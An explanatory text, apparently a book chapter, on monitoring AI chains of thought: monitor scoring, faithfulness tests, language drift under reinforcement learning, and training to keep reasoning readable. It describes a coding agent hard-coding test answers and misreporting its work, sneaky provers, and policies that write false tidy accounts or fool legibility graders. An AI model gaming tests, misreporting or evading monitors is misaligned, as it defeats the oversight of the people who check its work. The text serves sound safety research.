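Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of question.

An *intervention* question is about whether a deliberate change, such as a hint, influenced the answer. A *process* question is about which steps the model took on a task that can be solved in only a few ways. For example, some mathematics problems can only be solved with certain theorems, so the researchers know that a correct solution must have used them. An *outcome-property* question is about a measurable feature of the result. For the date function, the monitor might have to determine whether the agent's code got around the tests.

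The score is the share of real cases in which the monitor raises an alarm, multiplied by the share of innocent cases in which it gives the all-clear. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) states the formula in this form. The score is called g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates.

Suppose a monitor reads 200 chains of thought from coding agents, half of which took a shortcut. It flags 80 of the 100 shortcuts and clears 90 of the 100 honest runs. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags each run with 50% probability scores about 0.25. It still helps to know both rates, because a monitor that flags 90 shortcuts and clears 80 honest runs also scores 0.72 but leaves someone with 20 false alarms to deal with instead of 10.

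Intervention questions need an adjustment, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains the formula. Suppose a model answers D in 10 of 100 runs without a hint and in 50 of 100 runs with one. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of those 50 answers. If the monitor flags 30 of the 50, the formula divides 30 by 40 to get 75%. It then multiplies this by the geometric mean of the all-clear rates with and without the hint. If both rates are 90%, the score is about 0.68.

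The 75% is the best case, since the model may have given some of the flagged answers even without the hint. If that is true of 10 of them, the monitor caught only 20 of the 40 answers that the hint caused, and the score should be 0.45. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) treats this part of the score as an upper bound on real detection for the same reason.

Testers can also inflate the score by choosing questions on which the hint happened to have a large effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the same tests to a newer model, describes how to avoid this by using one batch of runs to select the questions and a fresh batch to calculate the score.

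According to Duzan and Stickland, Guan and colleagues report overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for leading models. Longer chains of thought generally scored higher, so a fair comparison between models needs chains of similar length. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions. Comparing the two is essential because the final answer alone can sometimes be enough for a monitor, as it was in Li and colleagues' hint study.

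An overall score can hide large differences between tasks. Duzan and Stickland calculated the same score for their casual influences and got 0.16, 0.18, 0.49 and 0.81 in four kinds of task. OpenAI used the same tests when it measured GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability.

### Using the account to predict the next answer

An accurate account of what a decision depended on should help a reader predict similar decisions. Harry Mayne and colleagues turned this into a test, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues used on three small reasoning models. A second model is given one case, such as a patient's medical measurements, and the first model's answer. It then predicts the first model's answer for a similar case, once without that model's chain of thought and once with it.

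For Qwen3-8B, the predictions were right 68.3% of the time without the chain of thought and 77.8% with it, so the chain of thought removed about 30% of the errors. No text could have removed them all, because the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Across the three models, the chains of thought provided about half of the improvement that a perfect predictor could have achieved.

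In the harder cases, where the model's answer differed between the two patients, the chain of thought made the predictions worse by 2 to 3 percentage points. Readers most need to know what caused the difference in these cases.

One example shows how an account can stop being true without looking any different. Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range, and for almost nobody else. Its chain of thought named glucose as the deciding factor, which helped predict the model's answer for the next patient. After training to write less, the model still named glucose as the main risk factor, but it predicted diabetes for only 91% of the patients in the diabetic range and for about a quarter of those with normal glucose. Using the text to predict the model's answers removed 76.7% of the prediction errors before this training and 11.8% after it.

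### Deliberating after the answer is settled

A chain of thought may also misrepresent when the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by applying three methods at many points in each chain of thought. The first used a *probe*, a small program trained to predict the model's final answer from its activations. The second interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. The third showed another AI model the text so far and asked whether it indicated an answer. The first two methods estimate what the model would answer at that point, and the third estimates what a reader could know from the text.

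On fairly easy exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the interruptions could often reveal the final answer almost from the start, while the reader could identify it only later. On hard science questions, the three methods started much closer together and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the probe's improvement differed from the reader's, with 0 meaning that they improved together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so even its reasoning on hard questions was partly for show.

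In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the model's final answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. A reader could easily conclude that the question was difficult and that the model had weighed the alternatives carefully.

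Boppana and colleagues also tested whether the extra text improved the answers. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its accuracy and wrote 68% less text.

But a probe's high confidence doesn't prove that the model's answer is final. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for an older version of the language. The model then took into account that the question was about Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's answer changed too.

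Visible changes of mind are some evidence of real uncertainty. Remarks in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or suddenly realised something appeared 2 times per 100 steps when the probe had been highly confident throughout, and 4.5 times per 100 steps otherwise. But these remarks did not consistently occur near shifts in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use them to find exactly when the model changed course. The study also covered only multiple-choice questions, where a probe just has to predict one of four answers. It would be much harder to tell when an agent had settled on a plan.

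### What each result allows a reader to conclude

| Test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | The model usually discloses this kind of hint on this kind of question. It may still hide other influences. | The text omits something that changed the answer, provided that the tester has ruled out chance. The rest may be accurate. |
| Altered reasoning | Changing the text changes the answer, so the model was using the text. Something else may have mattered too. | The model did not need the altered passage, or it noticed and repaired the damage. |
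| Monitor's score | This monitor can detect this property in similar tasks. The chain of thought deserves the credit only if a monitor without it does worse. | The evidence is missing from the text, or the monitor overlooked it. Someone has to read the missed cases to find out which. |
| Predicting similar cases | The text is a useful guide to what the model will do in similar cases. | The text is misleading or uninformative, or the model is too inconsistent for any text to help. |
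| Settled answer | The text kept pace with the model's progress towards its answer. The reasoning may still be wrong. | The later deliberation probably did not decide the answer, which may still be right. |

All of these results are rates over many runs, so a good score doesn't show that any one report is true. Repeating the work with one thing changed is often a better way to check a single report. The team with the date function could give the agent the same task several times with the five test dates visible and several times with them hidden. If the code contains the five expected answers only when the agent can see the dates, the visible tests led to the shortcut, and an honest report would have had to mention that.

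## Why the language drifts

Both o3, which wrote "disclaim disclaim vantage", and Mythos 5, which wrote chains of card symbols, first learned to write from human text, so something later in their training moved them away from it. Researchers had seen this happen by 2017 in much smaller agents, which were simple enough that the cause is fairly easy to find.

### Codes invented from nothing

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents in a simulated flat world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal that might involve another agent, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark. At every step, each agent could send the others one of 20 symbols. The symbols had no assigned meaning, and the agents never saw any human language.

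The agents settled on a small code, with separate symbols for the landmark colours, the actions and, in larger groups, the other agents. They usually sent the action first, because a listener that received the "go" symbol could start moving before it received the landmark's colour. When a world had only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it, because the listener could act without one.

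Besides rewarding success, Mordatch and Abbeel penalised large vocabularies, deducted a small amount from the reward for every symbol, and gave a bonus when agents could predict one another's goals. These extra terms favoured a code that was compact and clear to other agents, but none of them favoured one that people could read.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) measured how well people could understand a code that AI agents had developed together. One agent saw two similar pictures and sent a message about one of them, and a second agent had to pick the right picture. When the two had learned together from scratch, the second agent was right 98% of the time. People who received the same messages were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

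### Agents that began in English

The best-known case of drift comes from Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised with each other for points. When both agents learned from this practice, their language diverged from English. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed and gave the other a round of imitation training after every four rounds of practice.

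That summer, news stories claimed that alarmed researchers had shut the system down because it had invented a secret language. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was continuing. Sentences like "Balls have zero to me to me to me" came from early experiments that rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal. Lewis's colleague Dhruv Batra compared the repetition to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of something, as an illustration of how such a code could work rather than a translation of that sentence.

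*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured the drift more precisely. The researchers trained two agents together to translate French into German, with one translating the French into English and the other translating that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. Both agents could already translate before this training, and the researchers had human translations of every sentence, so they could check the intermediate English as well as the final German.

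Translations were scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the human versions. The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table" and went on repeating the last word. The message never mentions a man, but the German translation does. In one run, the agent came to use "punk" to mean "child", writing it in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child", although nothing in its training data connected the two words.

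Most of the improvement did not depend on the strange English. When Lee and colleagues froze the first agent, so that its English could not change, and trained only the second, the German still improved to 22.37, about three quarters of the full gain. The strange English was also repetitive, not an efficient shorthand. The agent had no reason to stop and tended to repeat itself, so distinct words fell from 87% of the words in a message before this training to 65% after it.

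Messages can also drift in meaning while remaining correct English. In another experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the picture it was describing. It once chose "Mike has a hat", which was also true of the other picture shown to the listener, so a human could only guess which was meant. The agent that had trained with the speaker picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had agreed on some extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. They call this *pragmatic drift* because the listener's interpretation of the message has changed. Checking the caption's grammar and accuracy would not reveal the change.

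### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same kind of side effect in a large general model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by outcome-based reinforcement learning alone, without first having it imitate worked examples. The company rewarded correct answers and reasoning placed between the required markers, but did not restrict what the model wrote between them. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

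DeepSeek's training method helps to explain how a habit like this can spread. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and the method compared each attempt's reward with the group average. Suppose four attempts are right and get 1 point each, and the other 12 get 0. After scaling, each right attempt has a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes all the tokens in the right attempts more likely and all the tokens in the wrong ones less likely, roughly in proportion to these weights, whether or not they helped. If a Chinese word happens to occur in three of the right attempts and four of the wrong ones, it gets a net weight of 3 × 1.7 − 4 × 0.6 = 2.7, even if it contributed nothing.

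Over thousands of questions, accidents like this should mostly cancel out, but a habit that tends to accompany right answers will keep becoming more common. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found such a habit in a small model. During training, the measured degree of language mixing on English mathematics problems rose from 25% to 100%. Among attempts at the same question, those that mixed languages scored higher on average than those that did not. This explains why the training reinforced the mixing, but it doesn't prove that mixing helped, because the mixed attempts may have differed in other ways, such as length.

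DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the model's earlier training, which included a lot of both English and Chinese. Two other studies fit this explanation. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder tasks but mostly return to the user's language for the answer, which is the part that training rewards. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that during reinforcement learning, reasoning in other languages reverts to the language that dominated pretraining, which severely damaged performance in languages with little training data. This drift may make the text easier for some people to read, but not for the person who asked in another language.

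The later model R1 is weaker evidence of what happens without any pressure to stay readable. DeepSeek first trained it to imitate reasoning that included filtered and hand-corrected text from R1-Zero, then rewarded it for keeping to one language (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025).

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, set out to prove when training allows drift and when it prevents it. They imagine a fixed distribution of human language, which gives the probability that people would write any particular chain of thought and answer in response to a question. The model has its own probability for each of the same texts. If P is the human probability of a text and M is the model's, then

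drift = the average over questions of Σ P × ln(P / M),

where the sum covers all possible texts. This is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from human language, and its unit is the nat. The drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. If it is half as likely as people to write each of the things they write, the drift is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If people sometimes write something that the model never would, the drift is infinite. Nobody can calculate this number for a real model, because nobody has the human distribution, but Sullivan and Koller can still prove things about it.

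Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift (Theorem 1). They imagine a model that always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. They then mix this model with the starting model, gradually increasing its share. The reward never falls as the share grows, but the drift eventually exceeds any limit. The reward therefore doesn't rule out such a path, though the theorem doesn't show that training is likely to take it.

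According to Theorem 2, supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below some finite limit. This training pushes a model to predict its example texts better, and a model that moved too far from them would predict them worse. But the limit depends on the examples and could be enormous, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance. For example, a model that imitated o3's reasoning would probably learn to write "disclaim" too. Sullivan and Koller accept that a given imitation run may drift further than a given reinforcement learning run.

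*Theorem 3* would matter most to a developer. For every limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that it may be impossible to keep reasoning monitorable without harming performance.

The proof starts with the best model that stays within the limit and mixes in a little of a perfect model that always gives the most likely correct answer. The mixture earns more reward than the best model within the limit, so it must exceed that limit. The perfect model has infinite drift because it never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give.

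### Testing the third theorem

The perfect model's drift can come entirely from its answers, because this definition counts being right more often than people as language drift. Suppose people split evenly between two answers to a question, and a model reasons exactly as people do but gives the right answer with probability 0.99. Its drift is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61 nats. If the probability rises to 0.999, the drift rises to 2.76 nats, even though every chain of thought is still in perfect English.

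The definition can also give a low score to a model that nobody can read, because the score depends on how often the model writes what people would write, and hardly at all on what it writes the rest of the time. The table adds two invented models that sometimes write gibberish.

| What the model does | How often people can read its reasoning | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons as people do, and is right 99% of the time | Always | 1.61 |
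| Reasons as people do, and is right 99.9% of the time | Always | 2.76 |
| Writes gibberish half the time, and otherwise writes and answers as people do | Half the time | 0.69 |
| Writes gibberish nine times in ten, and otherwise writes and answers as people do | One time in ten | 2.30 |

A limit of 2.5 nats would allow the model that writes gibberish 90% of the time and forbid the one that reasons in perfect English and is right 99.9% of the time. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that reasoning has to become unreadable as models improve.

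In the example, loosening the limit on drift from 1.61 to 2.76 nats raises the model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how quickly reward rises with drift, and that the answer probably depends on the task.

The paper argues that the drift in Theorem 3 is still language drift, even though it can come from the answers alone. On a task that people find very hard, most human reasoning leads to wrong answers. If a model kept reasoning as people do and still gave right answers, it would often write a mistaken argument followed by a correct conclusion, so the words of the argument could no longer mean what they normally do.

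This is possible, as "Mike has a hat" shows. But a model can also improve by writing more often the good arguments that people rarely write. Suppose one person in 100 finds the right argument, and a model writes that same argument 99 times in 100. The model's drift is about 4.5 nats, more than that of any model in the table, even though a person has written the same argument.

In practice, keeping the language close to English can even help. When Lee and colleagues also rewarded their first agent for writing plausible English that matched a picture of the scene, the English score recovered from 12.38 to as much as 26.24, and the German score rose from 24.51 to about 28. Some of the gain probably came from the captions and pictures, which gave the agents extra information to learn from. But DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language slightly reduced its performance. Sullivan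 and Koller think Theorem 3 may explain losses like this one, but they have not yet tested the theorem by experiment.

### Thirty small training runs

Sullivan and Koller's experiments concern the other two theorems, and why drift happens in some training runs but not in others. They cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. If a model can nearly do a task already, training only has to bring out an existing ability, and the language need not change much. If the task is really new to the model, training has to discover new behaviour, and they hypothesize that new ways of writing then appear as a side effect.

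They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with imitation, for 30 runs in total. They then ran the partial-trace test with three other small models as readers, and withheld the question so the readers had to rely on the reasoning.

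After answering a question, the untrained models went on to invent and answer more questions until they ran out of space. The score counted the last answer, so a model could solve the problem and still fail, as Qwen often did. Qwen's first or last answer was right in about 61% of cases, so roughly two thirds of its improvement under reinforcement learning could come from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems at all, and much more of the task was new to them.

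| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training, counting the first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, with accuracy matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Difference in legibility to separate runs of the same model | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

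The differences are areas between two curves, one for each training method. A negative number means readers guessed better from the imitation-trained model's text, but −0.24 does not mean 24% fewer correct guesses. Llama and Gemma became less legible under reinforcement learning than under imitation, and Qwen did not, as the hypothesis predicts. The result held when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of each model with similar accuracy. To check that the models were using their reasoning, they also gave each model chains of thought from other questions, and the original answers became less likely.

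The drift was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and takes off 30%. Llama labeled the $100 "the total cost of the dog", though the problem never gives the dog's price, and still arrived at $70. In another, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" where it needed 25 − 2. Gemma once wrote that a child named Lily had 100 friends instead of 50, but still reached the right total. A person can easily read all of this, but the words are less closely tied to the calculation.

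These results are too limited to establish the novelty explanation. The task was familiar only to Qwen, which also differs from the other two models in size and earlier training. Gemma started with the least knowledge of the task but drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Gemma succeeding too rarely for the reward to change it much. This is plausible, but it implies that drift should be greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, and three models on one set of problems can't test that. They also compared the two kinds of training only with each other, so part of the gap may exist because imitation made the text clearer than it had been before.

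The last row of the table shows whether separate runs drift in the same direction. The readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. For Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement learning runs understood each other less well than the imitation runs did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run developed its own way of writing, so even a model trained on the same tasks may be a poor monitor.

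Reinforcement learning may instead have made these models worse at following any unfinished text. Sullivan and Koller could test this by also having each run read its own traces under the same conditions. If a run could follow its own traces but not those of other runs, that would be good evidence of separate dialects. Their conclusion is compatible with how well the July agents understood one another, since copies of a single trained model share all of its drift.

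### Compression, leftover habits and missing pressure

Outcome-based training allows a model's language to drift, but this doesn't explain why it drifts. The odd text may be a useful compression of the reasoning, or it may be a leftover habit that serves no function. The language may also change randomly because nothing constrains it.

If drift is compression, the new text should work as well in fewer tokens, or better in the same number. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did drop symbols they didn't need. Sullivan and Koller also cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress text until people could not read it but models still could. Mixed-language reasoning scores higher, which suggests that some drift is useful, though not necessarily because it is shorter. But Lee and colleagues' agents became more repetitive, and so did o3 when it got stuck in loops. Abbreviations may not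 save tokens either, because many common English words are a single token and an unusual abbreviation may take two.

Leftover habits follow naturally from the way reward works. A phrase that occurs in successful attempts gets some of the credit, whether or not it helped. Once the phrase occurs in every attempt, right or wrong, comparing the attempts provides no reason to drop it. Jose's experiment with QwQ somewhat supports this explanation, because an attempt's legibility had almost no relation to whether its answer was right. Sullivan and Koller see the loss of accuracy in Jose's cutting experiment as a sign that the illegible text was useful, but the cuts may also have removed readable reasoning.

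The best-supported explanation of why drift is possible at all is that training put no pressure on the models to stay readable. This was true of the bargaining agents, the translation agents and R1-Zero, and the translation agents' language largely recovered once the reward included good English. If separate runs do develop separate dialects, that fits too, since drift without this pressure has no preferred direction. But the explanation is incomplete, because R1-Zero's language mixing and the collapse into a dominant language both went towards something the model had learned in pretraining. Habits from pretraining, usefulness and chance probably all affect where the language goes, to degrees that vary by case.

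A better experiment would replace the strange text instead of deleting it. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example writes "root unk; 5x exp pinned" in its notes. Researchers could change this to "I have not found the cause, so I have fixed the five expected answers", let the agent continue many times from each version, and compare the results. If the agent does equally well with the plain version, the shorthand saved at most some tokens, and the agent could write readable notes with little loss. If it does worse, either the translation left out something useful, or the agent has become so used to the shorthand that it works less well from plain English. Giving the agent longer practice with plain notes could help distinguish these two explanations.

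### The reader's part in the problem

These explanations all concern faults in the text, but a text can also be unreadable because the reader lacks the concepts it uses. A mathematical proof may be clear to a specialist and meaningless to everyone else, even if its language hasn't drifted. Such a reader needs to learn the subject, because rewriting the proof in simpler words may not be enough.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take this argument further in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggesting that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Human languages already differ in the distinctions they make. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue, where English has one. An English speaker can easily learn that distinction, but Pierucci and colleagues think some of a model's distinctions might not be translatable. Researchers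 might be able to detect such a distinction in the model's activations, change it and predict the effects without being able to say what it means.

The argument is about activations, not written text, and it shows only that such distinctions are possible, not that models use them. Most of the drifted language in the early experiments turned out to have ordinary meanings. For example, "punk" meant "child". It would therefore be premature to blame an unreadable chain of thought on alien concepts without first trying to decode it with a glossary.

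"Mike has a hat" shows how the two problems could combine. There is a word for brightness, but if the listener was responding to a slight difference in it, people might not be able to see that difference. Researchers could still measure the pixels to find out which pictures the message went with, and then predict the listener's choice without seeing the difference themselves.

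## Training a system to stay readable

Outcome-based training fully rewards a right answer however the model words its reasoning, so a developer who wants readable text has to take other steps. They can start from readable examples, limit how much training changes the model, reward readable text, or train only the final report. Some of these steps reduce accuracy, and some can make the text easier to read but less true.

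### Starting from readable examples

A developer can train a model to imitate clear reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek did this for R1 with thousands of examples in a conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1* gives test scores for each stage of training, so readers can roughly estimate how much this training lowers performance.

| Stage | US maths competition (AIME) | Chinese maths olympiad | Hard science questions (GPQA) | Following instructions |
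|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, with no examples | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after imitating the examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after its first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

The second row overstates how much readability lowers performance, because R1 had not yet had any reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had completed 10,400 steps. DeepSeek also attributes the lower scores to the small number of examples. The finished R1 beats R1-Zero on AIME but trails it by about 9 points on the olympiad and 4 on the science questions. By then R1 had also trained on writing and general conversation, so readability may account for only part of the gap.

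Another of DeepSeek's reservations about human examples is that people often leave out the steps where they reflect on and check their work. A model that imitates them may learn to leave out those steps too.

A system that starts out readable may also become less so during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with a model trained on human-written mathematics, then rewarded it only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at the start, but became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

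### Limiting how far the model moves

To preserve a readable start, developers can penalise the model for moving away from it. They keep a copy of the starting model and compare the two models' probabilities for whatever the trained model writes. In a simple version,

reward = accuracy − β × Σ M × ln(M / S),

where M is the trained model's probability of a text, S is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, like Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift, but it averages over what the model writes instead of what people write. Gibberish therefore counts heavily.

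Suppose the starting model would write a particular nonsense passage once in a billion attempts, and the trained model writes it half the time but otherwise writes as before. The divergence between them is about 9.7 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalty is just under 0.01, so writing the nonsense increases the total reward if it raises accuracy by one percentage point. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.97, almost as large as the reward for a right answer.

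DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero. It also replaced the comparison copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how quickly the model could change but did little to limit the total change. Kirchner and colleagues also used a small penalty in the run that ended in unintelligible solutions. A much stronger penalty might have kept the text readable, but it would also have discouraged good new arguments, because it applies to them as well as to bad new wording.

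A team in SPAR, a research programme in AI safety, tested several training settings in 2025–26 on two small models that had learned to reason by imitating R1. In some runs, the team rewarded the model for moving away from its starting point instead of penalising it. The model often still solved the problem in plain language, then added a long string of repeated punctuation or other junk, which made its output different without changing its reasoning. The team compared ordinary penalties mainly by accuracy and by whether the model could avoid a given word on request, so the comparison offers little evidence about legibility.

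The sampling temperature had a clearer effect. A model picks each token partly at random, and the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. When the team trained at a temperature of 1.5 and added a small reward for unpredictability, several runs kept or improved their accuracy on school maths while producing more and more odd tokens. At 1.3, or without the extra reward, the team saw little or no odd text. A longer run on a more varied set of about 64,000 problems produced nonsense even without the extra reward, and continued to do so when the team returned the temperature to 1.

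The useful reasoning was still legible between the pieces of nonsense, which seemed to serve no purpose. Words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared in several independent runs, so the nonsense was at least partly shared, unlike the separate dialects that Sullivan and Koller suspect. Avoiding very high temperatures is an easy precaution, but the team calls this setting somewhat unrealistic, so high temperature may not explain drift in commercial models.

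Length limits mostly produced worse reasoning, not the shorthand the team expected. After training on about 30,000 problems with a target of 50 tokens, the model hit the target exactly but mostly stopped doing useful calculation. When the team reduced the limit gradually, the model got down to about 180 tokens, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. With a target of 500 tokens, the model occasionally invented a second question to fill the space. These results are mildly reassuring about length limits, though a larger model might be better at inventing a useful shorthand.

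### Rewarding one language

To address R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese, DeepSeek added a language reward to the other rewards. It equals the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English and correctness is worth 1 point, a right answer with reasoning entirely in English earns 2 points, a right answer with half its reasoning words in Chinese earns 1.5, and a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English earns 1.

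In DeepSeek's comparison, training with the language reward left performance about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. A program can calculate the reward without an AI grader, which leaves less room for error.

People who don't use English can lose more when a model is trained without a language reward. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a small multilingual model that became more accurate when its developers removed the language reward, but then answered every question in English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* found the same pull towards a dominant language. R1 may also reason in English when the question is in another language, because DeepSeek optimised it only for Chinese and English.

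Counting words doesn't measure meaning, so "Disclaim disclaim vantage" and the coding agent's "All date formats verified" would both get full marks for English.

### Training against a weaker checker

A more ambitious reward depends on whether a weaker reader can check the text. Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the *prover*, against a small one, the *verifier*. In each round, the verifier first learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The next verifier also trained on these solutions, so it became harder to fool.

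The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they could judge these solutions about as well as the starting model's. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. The paper calls this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and that of the model trained only for correct answers at 80%.

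A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped, but it makes sense that the verifier has to be weak enough to need a clear explanation while still being able to follow it.

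Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained one, the solver, only to get answers right, and then trained the other to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form. On school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the rewritten solutions got 56.9%. Their version of the older method got 22.3%, but its model had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have contributed to the low score. They also used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

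They call the rewriting model "faithful" because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. Matching answers is a much weaker property than faithfulness as defined earlier, because the rewritten solution can reach the same answer by a different route. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the rewriting model has the same task as the sneaky one, according to the theory, which is to make a wrong answer convincing.

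The 2024 method has a similar limit. A checkable solution helps a reader decide whether the answer is right, but it doesn't have to describe how the model found the answer. This matters less for a mathematical proof than for an agent's account of why it changed some code.

Developers also can't assume that their usual AI graders will favour text that a weaker reader can use. Roytburg and colleagues found that scores from openly available reward models, which grade text during training, did not track how much a trace helped the small models.

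### Three policies and one reward

An invented example shows what can go wrong when a developer rewards readability. Suppose training can lead to one of three *policies*, or ways for the model to behave.

Policy A solves the tasks with an accuracy of 0.80 and writes shorthand, for a readability score of 0.30. Policy B explains its real reasoning in full sentences. It scores 0.95 for readability, but its accuracy is 0.77. The developer sets

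reward = accuracy + w × readability,

where w is the weight on readability. B earns more than A when 0.77 + 0.95w is greater than 0.80 + 0.30w. That is true once w exceeds 0.03 / 0.65, or about 0.046. Even a small weight is enough, and the developer gets far more readable text for 3 percentage points of accuracy.

Policy C works the way A does but writes a tidy false account. It scores 0.80 for accuracy and 0.95 for readability.

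| Weight on readability | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 0.806 | 0.789 | 0.819 |
| 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.848 |
| 0.50 | 0.950 | 1.245 | 1.275 |

C scores higher than both of the others at every positive weight. Raising the weight doesn't help B catch up, because B and C have the same readability score and C's accuracy is 0.03 higher.

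The developer could add a grader that deducts 1 point for each account it flags as false. Without the grader, policy C scores an average of 0.03 points higher than policy B. If the grader flags 10% of C's accounts and wrongly flags 5% of B's, C loses 0.05 points more than B on average, so B scores higher. If it wrongly flags 8% of B's, C loses only 0.02 points more and still scores higher. Even with a grader accurate enough to put B ahead, training would favour any new policy whose false accounts the grader can't detect.

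Policy C may not always be available, because a model may need to write out its real working on a hard problem, and training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. The danger is greatest for a report, because the model writes it after finishing the work. The agent that hard-coded five dates can write "I corrected the handling of months" without changing the code.

Readability scores can also be wrong because a model has learned to fool the grader. The SPAR team cites an earlier experiment in which models easily learned to do this to an AI that graded legibility.

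### The dispute over grading chains of thought

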